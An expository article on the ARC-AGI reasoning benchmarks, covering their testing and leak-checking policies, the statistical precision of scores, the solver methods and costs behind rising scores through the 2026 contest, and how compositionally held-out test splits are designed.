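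The policy also limits whom ARC Prize tests. To qualify, a commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many paying customers has to build models that are good at more than one benchmark. Independent developers can also apply if their code is open source and finishes within 12 hours. Each score comes from a single run that costs at most $10,000. Some of ARC Prize's donors are AI labs whose models it tests. ARC Prize says that donors get no access to the hidden tasks and cannot delay or edit results, and three outside academics review the policy, though not each result.

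All this depends on companies keeping their word, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Everyone can train on the public tasks, so overfitting should raise the public score first, and if the gap later closes, that could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked too. This check is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-2 because a system that hasn't overfit should show almost no gap, and any gap has to close as scores approach 100%, with or without a leak.

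Competitors submit their code for the private set, and it runs where the tasks are stored. In the 2025 contest, each entry had 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access, to solve all 240 hidden tasks. Competitors saw only their semi-private scores during the contest. The organisers calculated the private scores once, after the contest closed, and each team had to publish its code before learning its private score.

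This solves the problem of the 10,000 scores for the private set but moves it to the semi-private set. The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries, so its leaderboard may have revealed more scores in just over seven months than the ARC-AGI-1 contests did in four editions. ARC Prize says it changed Kaggle's score reporting to reduce this kind of data mining. The competitors are also not the companies on the commercial leaderboard, so what a contest team learns from its scores has no obvious route into a commercial model.

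### How precise a score on 120 tasks is

Even with no leaks at all, 120 tasks give a fairly rough measurement. Suppose that a system would solve a share *p* of all the tasks that the organisers could have written in this way. On a sample of *n* tasks, counting each as right or wrong, its score will typically miss *p* by about one standard error:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

For a system that solves 90 of 120 tasks, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 120), or 4.0 percentage points. The score will be within roughly two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

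| Score | Tasks solved | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 2.0 points | 1% to 9% |
| 50% | 60 | 4.6 points | 41% to 59% |
| 75% | 90 | 4.0 points | 67% to 83% |
| 90% | 108 | 2.7 points | 85% to 95% |

Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, which seems sensible given the first row. Sampling error also matters at the contest's grand prize threshold of 85%, or 102 of the 120 private tasks. A system with a true rate of 80% has about a one in ten chance of reaching that threshold by luck, and with many teams competing, one may well do so.

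Differences between sets are noisier still, because both scores have error. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a solver that scored 76.1% on the public evaluation set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The 3.2-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 5.6 points, so it isn't evidence that the solver had overfitted to the public tasks.

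ARC Prize requires an independent submission's scores on the two ARC-AGI-2 sets to be within three points of each other. If the sets were random draws, an honest system with a true success rate of 75% would fail this check nearly six times out of ten. Matching the sets for difficulty should reduce the noise somewhat, but only to the extent that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. The three-point limit therefore looks too strict for a failure to be a reliable sign of cheating.

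Comparing two systems on the same 120 tasks is easier, since only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If one system solves eight tasks that the other misses, and misses three that the other solves, it leads by five tasks, or 4.2 points, with a standard error of 2.8 points. That lead is some evidence that the first system is better, but a lead of one or two points between neighbours on a leaderboard usually means very little.

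### What the static splits hold out

These error ranges only measure how well 120 tasks represent other tasks from the same source. In both static versions, the hidden tasks use new rules but come from largely the same authors and selection process as the public evaluation tasks, so the split is in-distribution.

Reviewers made sure that no single program would solve two of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks they compared. Tasks that pass this check can still have a lot in common. For example, "paint the largest object red" and "crop the grid to the largest object" need different programs, but both programs have to start by finding the largest object. The reviewers also compared only tasks that had qualified through human testing. The organisers had excluded the old ARC-AGI-1 training tasks from that testing, so the check as they describe it did not compare hidden tasks with those training tasks.

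ARC has no list of primitives, so its splits do not hold out specified combinations of them. ARC Prize compares the training set to learning the symbols of school mathematics and the evaluation set to solving algebra equations with them, but scores are hard to interpret that way without a list of the primitives. If a system fails a hidden task, the score doesn't show whether it lacked a primitive or couldn't combine the primitives it needed. If it succeeds, it may have already seen the same combination in one of the 1,000 training tasks or in practice tasks that its developer generated.

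### ARC-AGI-3 turns the arrangement around

Secrecy doesn't fully protect hidden tasks that come from the same source as the public ones. A developer can ask a model to invent tasks in the ARC format, solve them, check each solution against the demonstration pairs, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this covers the likely tasks so densely that the training data will include close relatives of most hidden tasks, even though nobody has seen them. Partly because models have shown that they recognise the format, the ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both static versions, deliberately or not. It can't say how much this raised scores.

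*ARC-AGI-3* proposes that hidden tests should differ in kind from anything public. ARC-AGI-2 has more than nine public tasks for every task in its private set, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, split equally between a semi-private and a private set. The foundation intends the public games as a demonstration and leaves scores on them off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves.

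The foundation deliberately made the hidden games *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they do not come from the same pool as the public ones. They cover a wider range of game mechanics, share few of them with the public games, and require players to combine more of what they have learned. The foundation also tries to keep the games different from each other. It treats two games as too similar if one program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If each separate program were 100 lines long, a joint program of 100 lines would mark the games as too similar. A joint program of 120 lines would pass, although the two solutions would share about 80 lines.

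The foundation screens its games against guessing, much as it screened ARC-AGI-2 tasks against brute force. A player making random moves should win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the easy opening levels. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The public and hidden games still have much in common. One studio made them all with the same software, and they all use a grid of 64 by 64 cells, 16 colours and a handful of possible actions. They also assume the same Core Knowledge. The hidden games differ in their mechanics, so developers can still generate practice games in the same format. The foundation gives no measure of how far the hidden games are from the public ones, and outsiders can't check because the hidden games are secret. These differences have not kept the hidden games hard for long either.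 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% on the semi-private set in one test set-up.

It isn't clear whether the public or hidden games are harder. In the ARC-AGI-3 paper, the foundation describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, for both people and machines. Its later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%, so those games don't look easy. It doesn't include counts for the hidden games, so it can't show which are harder. For independent submissions on ARC-AGI-3, the policy allows the public and semi-private scores to differ by up to 15 points.

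## How systems reached high scores

In the ARC Prize contests, the best score on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Entries ran offline on limited hardware in both years. Commercial models also made large gains on the semi-private set, usually at a much higher cost per task.

Some systems work by *induction*, stating the rule, usually as a program, and running it on the test input. Others work by *transduction*, predicting the output grid without stating a rule.

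| Method | What the system adjusts for each task | Where the answer comes from | States a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over a fixed list | A sequence of hand-written operations | The sequence, run on the test input | Yes |
| Language models that write programs | A program, or instructions in English | The program or instructions, applied to the test input | Yes |
| Test-time training | The weights of a pretrained network | The network | No |
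| Small networks trained from scratch | The weights of a new network | The network | No |
| Reasoning models | A long chain of written reasoning | The model | Sometimes, in words |
| Offline coding agents | Programs and candidate grids | A program, or an agent's revision of its output | Yes |

### Search over a fixed list of operations

The best programs of the 2020 contest used the simplest form of induction, searching for a sequence of operations from a hand-written list. A person can read the resulting rule and check it. But the search can't find a rule that the list can't express, and the number of sequences grows so fast with length that it can't find long rules either.

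In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a system could get without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, scores 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of the 120 tasks. It uses 30 seconds of processor time per task, which costs $0.000035. Like the second-place program of 2020, it evolves its candidates, and it guides the search with pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge.

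AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the task. This idea, known as *minimum description length*, also underlies one of the neural methods below. A sender who wants to transmit a task's output grids to someone who already has the inputs could write out every cell, using about 3.3 bits per cell for a choice among ten colours. Alternatively, the sender could transmit a rule, plus a correction for each cell the rule gets wrong. The best rule is the one that takes the fewest bits in total, including its corrections.

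The quarter-turn task from the first section has 27 cells in its three demonstration outputs. A correction has to name one of the 27 cells (4.8 bits) and give its colour (3.3 bits), so it costs about 8.1 bits. Suppose that a simple rule takes 20 bits to write and that adding an exception takes another 15:

| Description of the outputs | Rule | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell written out | 0 bits | 90 bits | 90 bits |
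| Mirror flip | 20 | 65 | 85 |
| Quarter turn | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Quarter turn, except for yellow cells | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The mirror flip gets Pair 1 right but puts eight cells wrong in the other two pairs, so it shortens the description by almost nothing. The plain quarter turn and the rule with an exception for yellow both fit all three pairs, so checking them against the demonstrations can't separate them. Description length can, because the exception adds 15 bits and corrects no errors. The plain quarter turn therefore gives the shortest description, and it is also the rule that most people would choose. The ranking does depend on the language in which the rules are written, though. If "everything except yellow" were a basic word in that language, the exception might add almost no length.

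AlexNot's score is about the same as that of the third-placed entry in the 2025 contest, a neural network that got 12.64%. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot, because its developers could see the public tasks, while the contest entry was tested on private ones. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. If NVARC alone would have scored about 24% there, as it did on the private set, then AlexNot added about 7.5 points, and NVARC misses roughly half of the tasks that AlexNot can solve.

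### Language models that write programs

A language model removes the need for a fixed list, because it can write a new program for each task in an ordinary programming language. A typical system works like this:

1. The model reads the demonstration pairs and writes a number of candidate programs.
2. The computer runs each candidate on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
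3. The model receives the better candidates, along with their mistakes, and writes revised versions.
4. Once a program reproduces every demonstration output, the computer runs it on the test input.

On the quarter-turn task, a model might write these two programs in turn:

```
def solve(grid):      # first attempt: mirror flip
    return [row[::-1] for row in grid]

def solve(grid):      # revision: clockwise quarter turn
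    return [list(row) for row in zip(*grid[::-1])]
```

The first program reproduces Pair 1. On Pair 2, it leaves the blue cell in the top row, but the correct output has it in the right-hand column. The model uses this mismatch to revise the program, and the new version reproduces all three pairs. Chollet and colleagues call this cycle a *refinement loop*, in which a system repeatedly revises a candidate solution based on how well it fits the demonstration pairs.

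This check is exact but only covers the demonstrations, so a program with the exception for yellow cells would also pass.

The approach did well before reasoning models arrived. In 2024 Jeremy Berman combined Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a genetic algorithm and a tool for running code. This system scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, while OpenAI's o1 scored at most 32% by itself. A later system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer trains a language model on the record of its own searches to make it better at writing and revising programs. In its analysis of that year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) reports that this system scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without hand-written operations.

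In 2025 Berman switched from evolving Python programs to evolving instructions in English. Eric Pang stayed with Python and built a system that collected reusable functions in a library as it worked. A short English sentence can express a rule such as "give each grey shape the colour of the block with the same number of holes", whereas a program needs code to find the shapes and count their holes. But a language model has to carry out the English instructions and may make mistakes on a large grid, while a computer runs a program exactly.

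### Training on the demonstration pairs

The winners of the 2024 and 2025 contests relied on transduction. They started with a language model trained on many ARC-style tasks. For each new task, they adjusted the model's weights on that task's demonstration pairs before asking for the answer, a technique called *test-time training*. The model outputs a grid, and whatever rule it has learned exists only as changes to its weights.

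Three demonstration pairs are very little to train on, so these systems create more through *augmentation*, which means rotating, reflecting and recolouring every grid in the task. A grid has eight orientations, and the nine non-black colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, so one task has up to 2.9 million versions, though many coincide if the task uses few colours. Some augmentations also change the rule. For example, if every grid of the quarter-turn task is reflected, the rule becomes an anticlockwise quarter turn. This does no harm, because the system can reflect its answer back.

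Augmentation also helps a system choose between answers. The system can predict the output for all eight orientations of the test input, then return each prediction to the original orientation. If five predictions agree on one grid, two agree on another, and one is different, the system submits the two most common grids as its attempts. Writing a grid as text separates vertical neighbours, so mistakes often depend on the grid's orientation and are less likely than the correct answer to recur after a quarter turn.

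The ARChitects, who won in 2024, used a related method. Their system computes the probability the network assigns to a candidate grid in each of several orientations, then multiplies the probabilities. A candidate with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 in two orientations scores 0.009, while one with 0.5 in both scores 0.25. The method therefore favors answers that are reasonably probable in every orientation.

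Chollet and colleagues describe what the top three teams in 2025 added to this. NVARC (24.03%) built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and trained its model on a large number of synthetic puzzles. The ARChitects came second (16.53%) with a language model that fills in the cells of a grid in any order and repeatedly revises its output, whereas language models normally write a grid from the first cell to the last and can't go back. MindsAI (12.64%) combined test-time training with voting across augmentations and several unusual training techniques.

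Induction and transduction seem to suit different tasks. Land cites work by Li and colleagues in which the two solved different families of ARC-AGI-1 problems and a combination did better than either alone. AlexNot's contribution to NVARC is consistent with this.

### Small networks trained from scratch

If test-time training contributes so much to high scores, the pretrained language model may not be needed. Several researchers have tested this with networks that start from random weights.

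CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, trains a new network on each task, using only that task's own grids. The network has 76,000 parameters, or adjustable weights. Like AlexNot, CompressARC applies minimum description length, but its "program" is a network, which has to reproduce all the task's known grids from a small store of numbers. The training objective adds up the information in that store, a penalty on the weights, and the information needed to correct the grids the network gets wrong. The search uses *gradient descent*, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce such a total. The missing test output adds nothing to the total, so the network fills it in with whatever its short description of the other grids implies.

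CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, even though its network trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Each task takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the organisers treat scores below 5% as noise.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singaporean company Sapient published in June 2025, is larger, with 27 million parameters. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design that Wang and colleagues say was inspired by the brain. After a round of computation, HRM produces a draft grid and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it feeds its work back in and tries to improve the draft. The paper reported 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 tasks, and the result attracted a lot of attention online.

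ARC Prize ran HRM on the semi-private sets, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The organisers then took the system apart to find out which components mattered, and ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes the results. All the figures are for the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set:

| Change to the system | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
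| Allow one revision of the draft instead of none | Gain of 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with many passes but answer in a single pass | Gain of more than 15 points over training with one pass |
| Train on the 400 evaluation tasks only | 31% instead of 41% |
| Use 300 augmentations of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. Repeated revision helped a great deal, mostly during training, since a network trained with revision did much better even when it had to answer without any.

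The fifth row concerns HRM, which had trained on 960 tasks: the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, 160 from the related ConceptARC collection, and the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks on which it was to be scored. When it answers, the network receives one input grid and a label identifying the task and the augmentation, but not the demonstration pairs. It has to have learned during training what the label means, so it can't attempt a task that was not in its training data. Removing the other 560 tasks lowered its score by only 10 points, so most of the score came from learning the evaluation tasks one by one.

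### Did HRM train on the test?

Some commentators objected that a model should not train on the tasks in the evaluation set if the aim is to see whether it can generalise to new tasks. One also pointed out that CompressARC reaches 20% by training on a single task, so a score of about 40% from training on all of them is less surprising than it looked.

HRM trains on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, but ARC Prize does not regard this as data leakage. HRM is not trained on the correct outputs for the test inputs, which are the outputs it is scored against. Every ARC solver may use the demonstration pairs, because they define the task. A language model receives them in its prompt, whereas HRM uses them to update its weights.

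The semi-private run supports ARC Prize's view. HRM trained during that run on tasks its developers had never seen, and still scored 32%, down from 41% on the public tasks. ARC Prize expected some drop because the two sets differ in difficulty, and considered this one on the high side of normal. It said that a system overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less.

The critics are right about how to describe the result, however. HRM fitted the rules of the evaluation tasks during training, with hours of computation and all the tasks available at once. "Trained on 1,000 tasks, then solved 41% of new ones" wrongly suggests that it learned to reason from one set of tasks and applied this to another. ARC Prize describes HRM as a form of test-time training without pretraining, similar to CompressARC, and guesses that the score would fall to about 21% if HRM trained on each task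 separately. Nobody had run that experiment when ARC Prize published its analysis.

### How far small networks go

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplified and improved on HRM. Its single network has 7 million parameters and keeps a current answer and a separate scratchpad of numbers. In each of up to 16 steps, it updates the scratchpad several times, using the question and the current answer, and then updates the answer. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 contest.

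Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reached nearly the same score with a plain transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Like HRM, the model trained on the public training tasks and on the evaluation tasks with the test answers hidden, and it used a learned label for each task. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Since an ordinary design nearly matches the specialised ones, the training procedure probably matters most here, as ARC Prize's experiments on HRM also suggested.

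*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in the 2026 contest. That is more than four times TRM's score and higher than the score of the 2025 winner, which started from a pretrained language model. The paper does not describe the network's training data, which makes the score hard to interpret. It would be much more impressive if the network had seen only the 1,000 public tasks than if it had trained on millions of generated puzzles, though both would count as training from scratch.

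### Reasoning models

Ordinary language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Scores rose sharply with *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, since known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. With 6 samples per task, o3-preview scored 75.7% at about $26 per task. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per task and produced 5.7 billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The second run used about 172 times as much computing as the first and scored about 12 points higher. ARC Prize estimated that paying a person to do the same work would cost about $5 per task.

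OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set. That set is meant for training, so the score was legitimate. However, ARC Prize could not say how much the training had helped, because it had no version without ARC training for comparison. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

To explain the jump, Chollet argued that an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures and fetches the one a prompt calls for, so it fails on ARC because a new task needs a new combination of procedures. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, so he could only speculate that it searches through many possible chains of reasoning, each of which works like a program written in English. He also saw a weakness in these programs compared with Python ones. A computer can't run them against the demonstration pairs, so another model has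 to judge them, and it can be wrong.

More reasoning isn't always necessary. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one ARC-AGI-1 task, but Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

By late 2025, developers were also adding refinement loops to commercial models from outside, using a harness that makes the model check and revise its work. The company Poetiq wrote one for Gemini 3 Pro. The model alone scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task. With the harness it scored 54% at about $31 per task, a result ARC Prize announced on 5 December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

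### Generating many answers and choosing well

Land's solver, which scored 72.9% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, generated up to 29 independent answers to each task with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of the full 29, eight came from models reading the grids as text, ten from models looking at pictures of them, and eleven from models writing code. Land slightly distorted the pictures because exact ones gave worse results. He suspects that a precise picture leads the model to reason cell by cell instead of looking at shapes. If the early answers agreed, the system stopped there to save the cost of generating the rest.

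Picking the right answer from the 29 was the hard part, because models often converge on the same wrong rule on difficult tasks, and a majority vote then picks the wrong grid. Land gave three copies of GPT-5.2 the full reasoning behind every answer and asked each to choose the two most likely grids or to construct a better one. Each first choice earned a grid two points and each second choice earned it one, and the solver submitted the two grids with the most points. In the public run, this method got seven more test grids right than a majority vote would have, and it accounted for 13% of the total cost.

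Land also found that telling models how to reason, or having them refine an answer repeatedly, made the results worse because the answers became too similar. This seems to conflict with Chollet and colleagues' view that refinement loops were the main source of progress in 2025, but the two findings may concern different kinds of refinement. Land's best code-writing models did refine their work, by running programs and fixing the errors. A model gets new information when its program fails on a demonstration pair, but it may get none from rereading its own prose, and is then likely to settle more firmly on its first idea.

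All 29 attempts at one public task failed. Its grids contain shapes that a person might see as spaceships with coloured particles inside, near the exhaust. The rule moves the particles to the nose, so each ship gets longer in its direction of travel.

### Offline coding agents

None of these commercial models could take part in the contest. The 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* again barred internet access, so contestants had to use models small enough to run on the contest's own machines. Solutions that scored at least 85% on the private set would earn a bonus prize.

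*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model work on the same task as *agents*, meaning that each can write files, run programs and act on the results. Each agent writes and tests a program for the rule in its own workspace. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate grids. The system therefore states explicit rules and runs them, but the grid it submits may include a correction that no program produced.

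The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters, which would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The four L4 graphics processors in Frieder's set-up have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some parts of the network, stored most of the rest at 3 bits per parameter, and trained the shrunken model to imitate the original. Other changes made it faster, which mattered because twelve hours on four processors allows only 12 minutes on one processor for each of the 240 hidden tasks. One of the two final submissions for ARC-AGI-2 also used weights trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

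Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. That is plausible, but the weaker 2026 entries give a rough idea of what the large language model added. AlexNot got 13.33% from search alone, and the 76-million-parameter network got 35.69% without a pretrained model. An agent that has learned to program from a huge amount of human code can write a flood fill (colouring in an enclosed area) or a symmetry test whenever a task needs one. AlexNot depends on what its developers built in, and a small network has to fit each new rule from a few grids.

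ARC Prize released the final results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The score equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks, and half a task is possible because some tasks have two test grids. Given that sample size, the system's true success rate on similar tasks is probably between 86% and 96%.

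### Scores and costs over time

The table gives the main results in order of date for each version of the test.

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | | |
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | Private | 20% | |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | Semi-private | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | Semi-private | 87.5% | $4,560 |
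| 2025 | HRM | Semi-private | 32% | $1.48 |
| February 2026 | Land's solver | Semi-private | 94.5% | $11.40 |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | | |
| November 2025 | NVARC | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | Semi-private | 52.9% | $1.90 |
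| February 2026 | Land's solver | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| December 2026 | Chen's Fields Model | Private | 91.25% | about $0.20 |

The last cost is an estimate based on the organisers' figure of $0.20 per task for the 2025 winner. Entries that year had twelve hours on four graphics processors, and Frieder had the same time and number of processors in 2026. For the ARC-AGI-1 results, ARC Prize calculated o3-preview's costs from OpenAI's later prices for a similar model, so they could be very inaccurate.

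The other costs are also less exact than they look. Land's solver cost $19.69 per task on the public set and $38.99 on the semi-private set, a difference Land attributes mainly to unreliable service. On the public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and repeated requests add to the bill. The semi-private run also used OpenAI's no-retention mode, which stopped the models from running their code and may have lowered the solver's score.

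Even with errors of that size, costs have clearly fallen. Fourteen months after the expensive o3-preview run on ARC-AGI-1, Land's solver beat its score at about 1/400 of the price. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 appeared only days after the result for Poetiq's harness on Gemini 3 Pro and, without a harness, came within about a point of that score at a sixteenth of the cost. Some of the gain from harnesses is therefore temporary, because the next model may reach similar scores without one.

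## How tests of unseen rule combinations are built

None of these scores shows whether a system can combine rules it learned separately. Chollet and colleagues wrote ARC-AGI-2 partly to test "the ability to combine known rules or concepts in novel ways", but without a list of primitives they couldn't check which rules a system already knew. To check this in practice, a designer has to write the rules as programs and know everything in the training data.

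### Programs that make tasks

RE-ARC, by Michael Hodel, is a set of programs for the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, one program generates new input grids and another computes the correct output. ARC-GEN covers the same 400 tasks. Both produce new grids for existing rules, but they differ in how much the new grids may differ from the originals.

In the pink-rectangle task from the first section, every original pair has the same number of rectangles, rectangle colour and grid size. RE-ARC varies all three, while ARC-GEN keeps them fixed unless the user asks for a variation. A generator that stays close to the original pairs may be too narrow. For example, it may never draw a rectangle with a hole. To guard against this, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that make each generator reproduce every original pair of its task.

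BARC, a collection that Li and colleagues built for their work on induction and transduction, contains many thousands of tasks with new rules. A language model made them by altering and combining *seeds*, which are programs that each reproduce one original puzzle. According to Moffitt, the seeds cover 27% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and nearly a third of them produce incorrect results. Anyone can find a mistake in a seed by comparing it with the original puzzle, but a rule that a model invented has no original to compare it with. A few faulty rules would make a test's scores wrong, though they do little harm in training data.

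Moffitt also ran BARC's solution programs on grids from the other two generators. All of them worked on ARC-GEN's grids, but only 3.7% worked on RE-ARC's. Many of the programs presumably assume details that were constant in the original task, such as the colour pink. The original demonstrations don't show whether "pink" is part of the rule, so whoever writes a generator has to decide.

Continual-ARC, which Lenton and colleagues built to measure what a system retains over a long stream of tasks, also has new, secret rules. Six AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 98 candidate rules, each with a generator and a solver. Four models then tried fresh examples to show how hard the rules were, and automatic filters kept 50. No person has tried any of them. ARC Prize could not use such rules, since it promises that people can solve every task. The lack of human testing matters less for Continual-ARC,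 which mostly compares a system with a copy of itself that has no memory of the stream.

| Generator | Where the rules come from | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| RE-ARC | 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | Grids, more varied than the originals |
| ARC-GEN | The same 400 tasks | Grids, close to the originals |
| BARC | A language model, starting from seeds | Rules and grids |
| Continual-ARC's private set | AI agents | Rules and grids, kept secret |

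None of these four generators was designed to hold out combinations, but RE-ARC does supply a list of parts. Hodel wrote all 400 rules with one library of 160 functions, 53 of which appear in ten or more of RE-ARC's task generators. Lenton and colleagues note that CodeIt, a program-writing system, used the same library to solve 59 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, although Hodel had designed it from the training tasks alone. The rules of at least those 59 tasks can therefore be written as combinations of functions that also serve the training tasks. This is only weak evidence that the tasks share parts, because some of the functions are very general. One, for example, applies any other function to every item in a collection, and with enough functions like that a long program can express almost any rule.

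### A recipe for the split

A compositionally held-out split tests new combinations of known primitives, and the definition in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) adds that every way of joining primitives should also occur in training. To build such a split, a designer can follow these steps:

1. Choose the primitives, and write each one so that it also works on the output of the others.
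2. List every combination up to some length.
3. Remove any combination that amounts to a shorter rule or to another combination on the list.
4. Hold out some of the rest, chosen so that each primitive is about as common in the test as in training.
5. Generate grids, and pick demonstrations that no simpler rule fits.
6. Check that nothing in the training procedure recreates a combination from the test.

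Splits tend to go wrong at steps 3, 5 and 6. Capone's held-out pairs failed at steps 3 and 6, and nearly all of them turned out not to be new.

Ma and Anand (2026) made the most thorough attempt at step 3 in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They generated random programs from 119 of Hodel's 160 functions, nested up to five deep. They call a program *reducible* if a shallower one computes the same thing. First they banned 85 pairs of functions that always make a program reducible. For example, recolouring twice gives the same result as the second recolouring alone, and enlarging a grid and then shrinking it by the same factor returns the original grid.

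Many other collapses are hard to foresee, so Ma and Anand also compared what programs do. They ran every program on the same 29 grids, chosen to be as different as possible, and rejected any program whose outputs all matched those of a shallower one. This catches a reducible program only if its shallower equivalent is in the comparison set. The set included all 587 one-step programs but only a sample of the two-step programs, because there are too many to list. The first sample of 5,000 covered about half of the possibilities and left roughly 10% of the three-step programs reducible. They noticed this only because an experiment gave a strange result, and they enlarged the sample to 33,000. In a final check of 500 two-step programs on 1,029 grids, they found two that were equivalent to a one-step program.

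A rule that needs two steps can look like a one-step rule in its demonstrations. If every demonstration grid is symmetric, "mirror, then recolour" gives the same outputs as "recolour". For step 5, Ma and Anand therefore picked the grid that ruled out the most one-step programs, then two more that each ruled out as many of the remaining programs as possible.

A small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) shows why step 6 is necessary. It uses 14 training tasks and 7 held-out ones, built from flips, one-cell shifts and recolouring to green. One held-out task shifts the picture left, which no training task does. But developers of ARC systems usually augment the training data by flipping and rotating whole tasks, which can turn a "shift right" task into a "shift left" task.

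A less obvious case is the held-out task "flip left to right, then shift right". The training task "shift up, then flip top to bottom" is the same as "flip top to bottom, then shift down". If the augmentation rotates both of its grids a quarter turn anticlockwise, the flip becomes left to right and the shift becomes right, which is exactly the held-out task. Ouellette removed such augmentations from the main comparison.

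### The older designs

Researchers were holding out combinations before anyone did it with ARC grids. In 2018 Barrett, Hill and colleagues published Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a set of puzzles in the style of an IQ test. Each puzzle shows a 3 by 3 arrangement of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks it from eight options. The hidden rule consists of one or more statements, and each statement names a relation, a kind of object and an attribute, as in "the size of the shapes increases along the row". The dataset comes in eight versions with different hold-outs:

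| What the test contains | Versions |
|---|---|
| New puzzles only | 1 |
| Colours and sizes between those seen in training, or beyond them | 2 |
| Rules about the colour of shapes, or about the type of lines, when training had none | 2 |
| 7 of the 29 possible statements | 1 |
| 40 of the 400 possible pairs of statements | 1 |
| 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | 1 |

In the version with 7 new statements, the relations, objects and attributes all occur in training, so each new statement is a new combination of them. If whole statements are treated as the primitives, however, each one is a new primitive. Whether a test item counts as a new combination always depends on which parts the designer treats as primitives.

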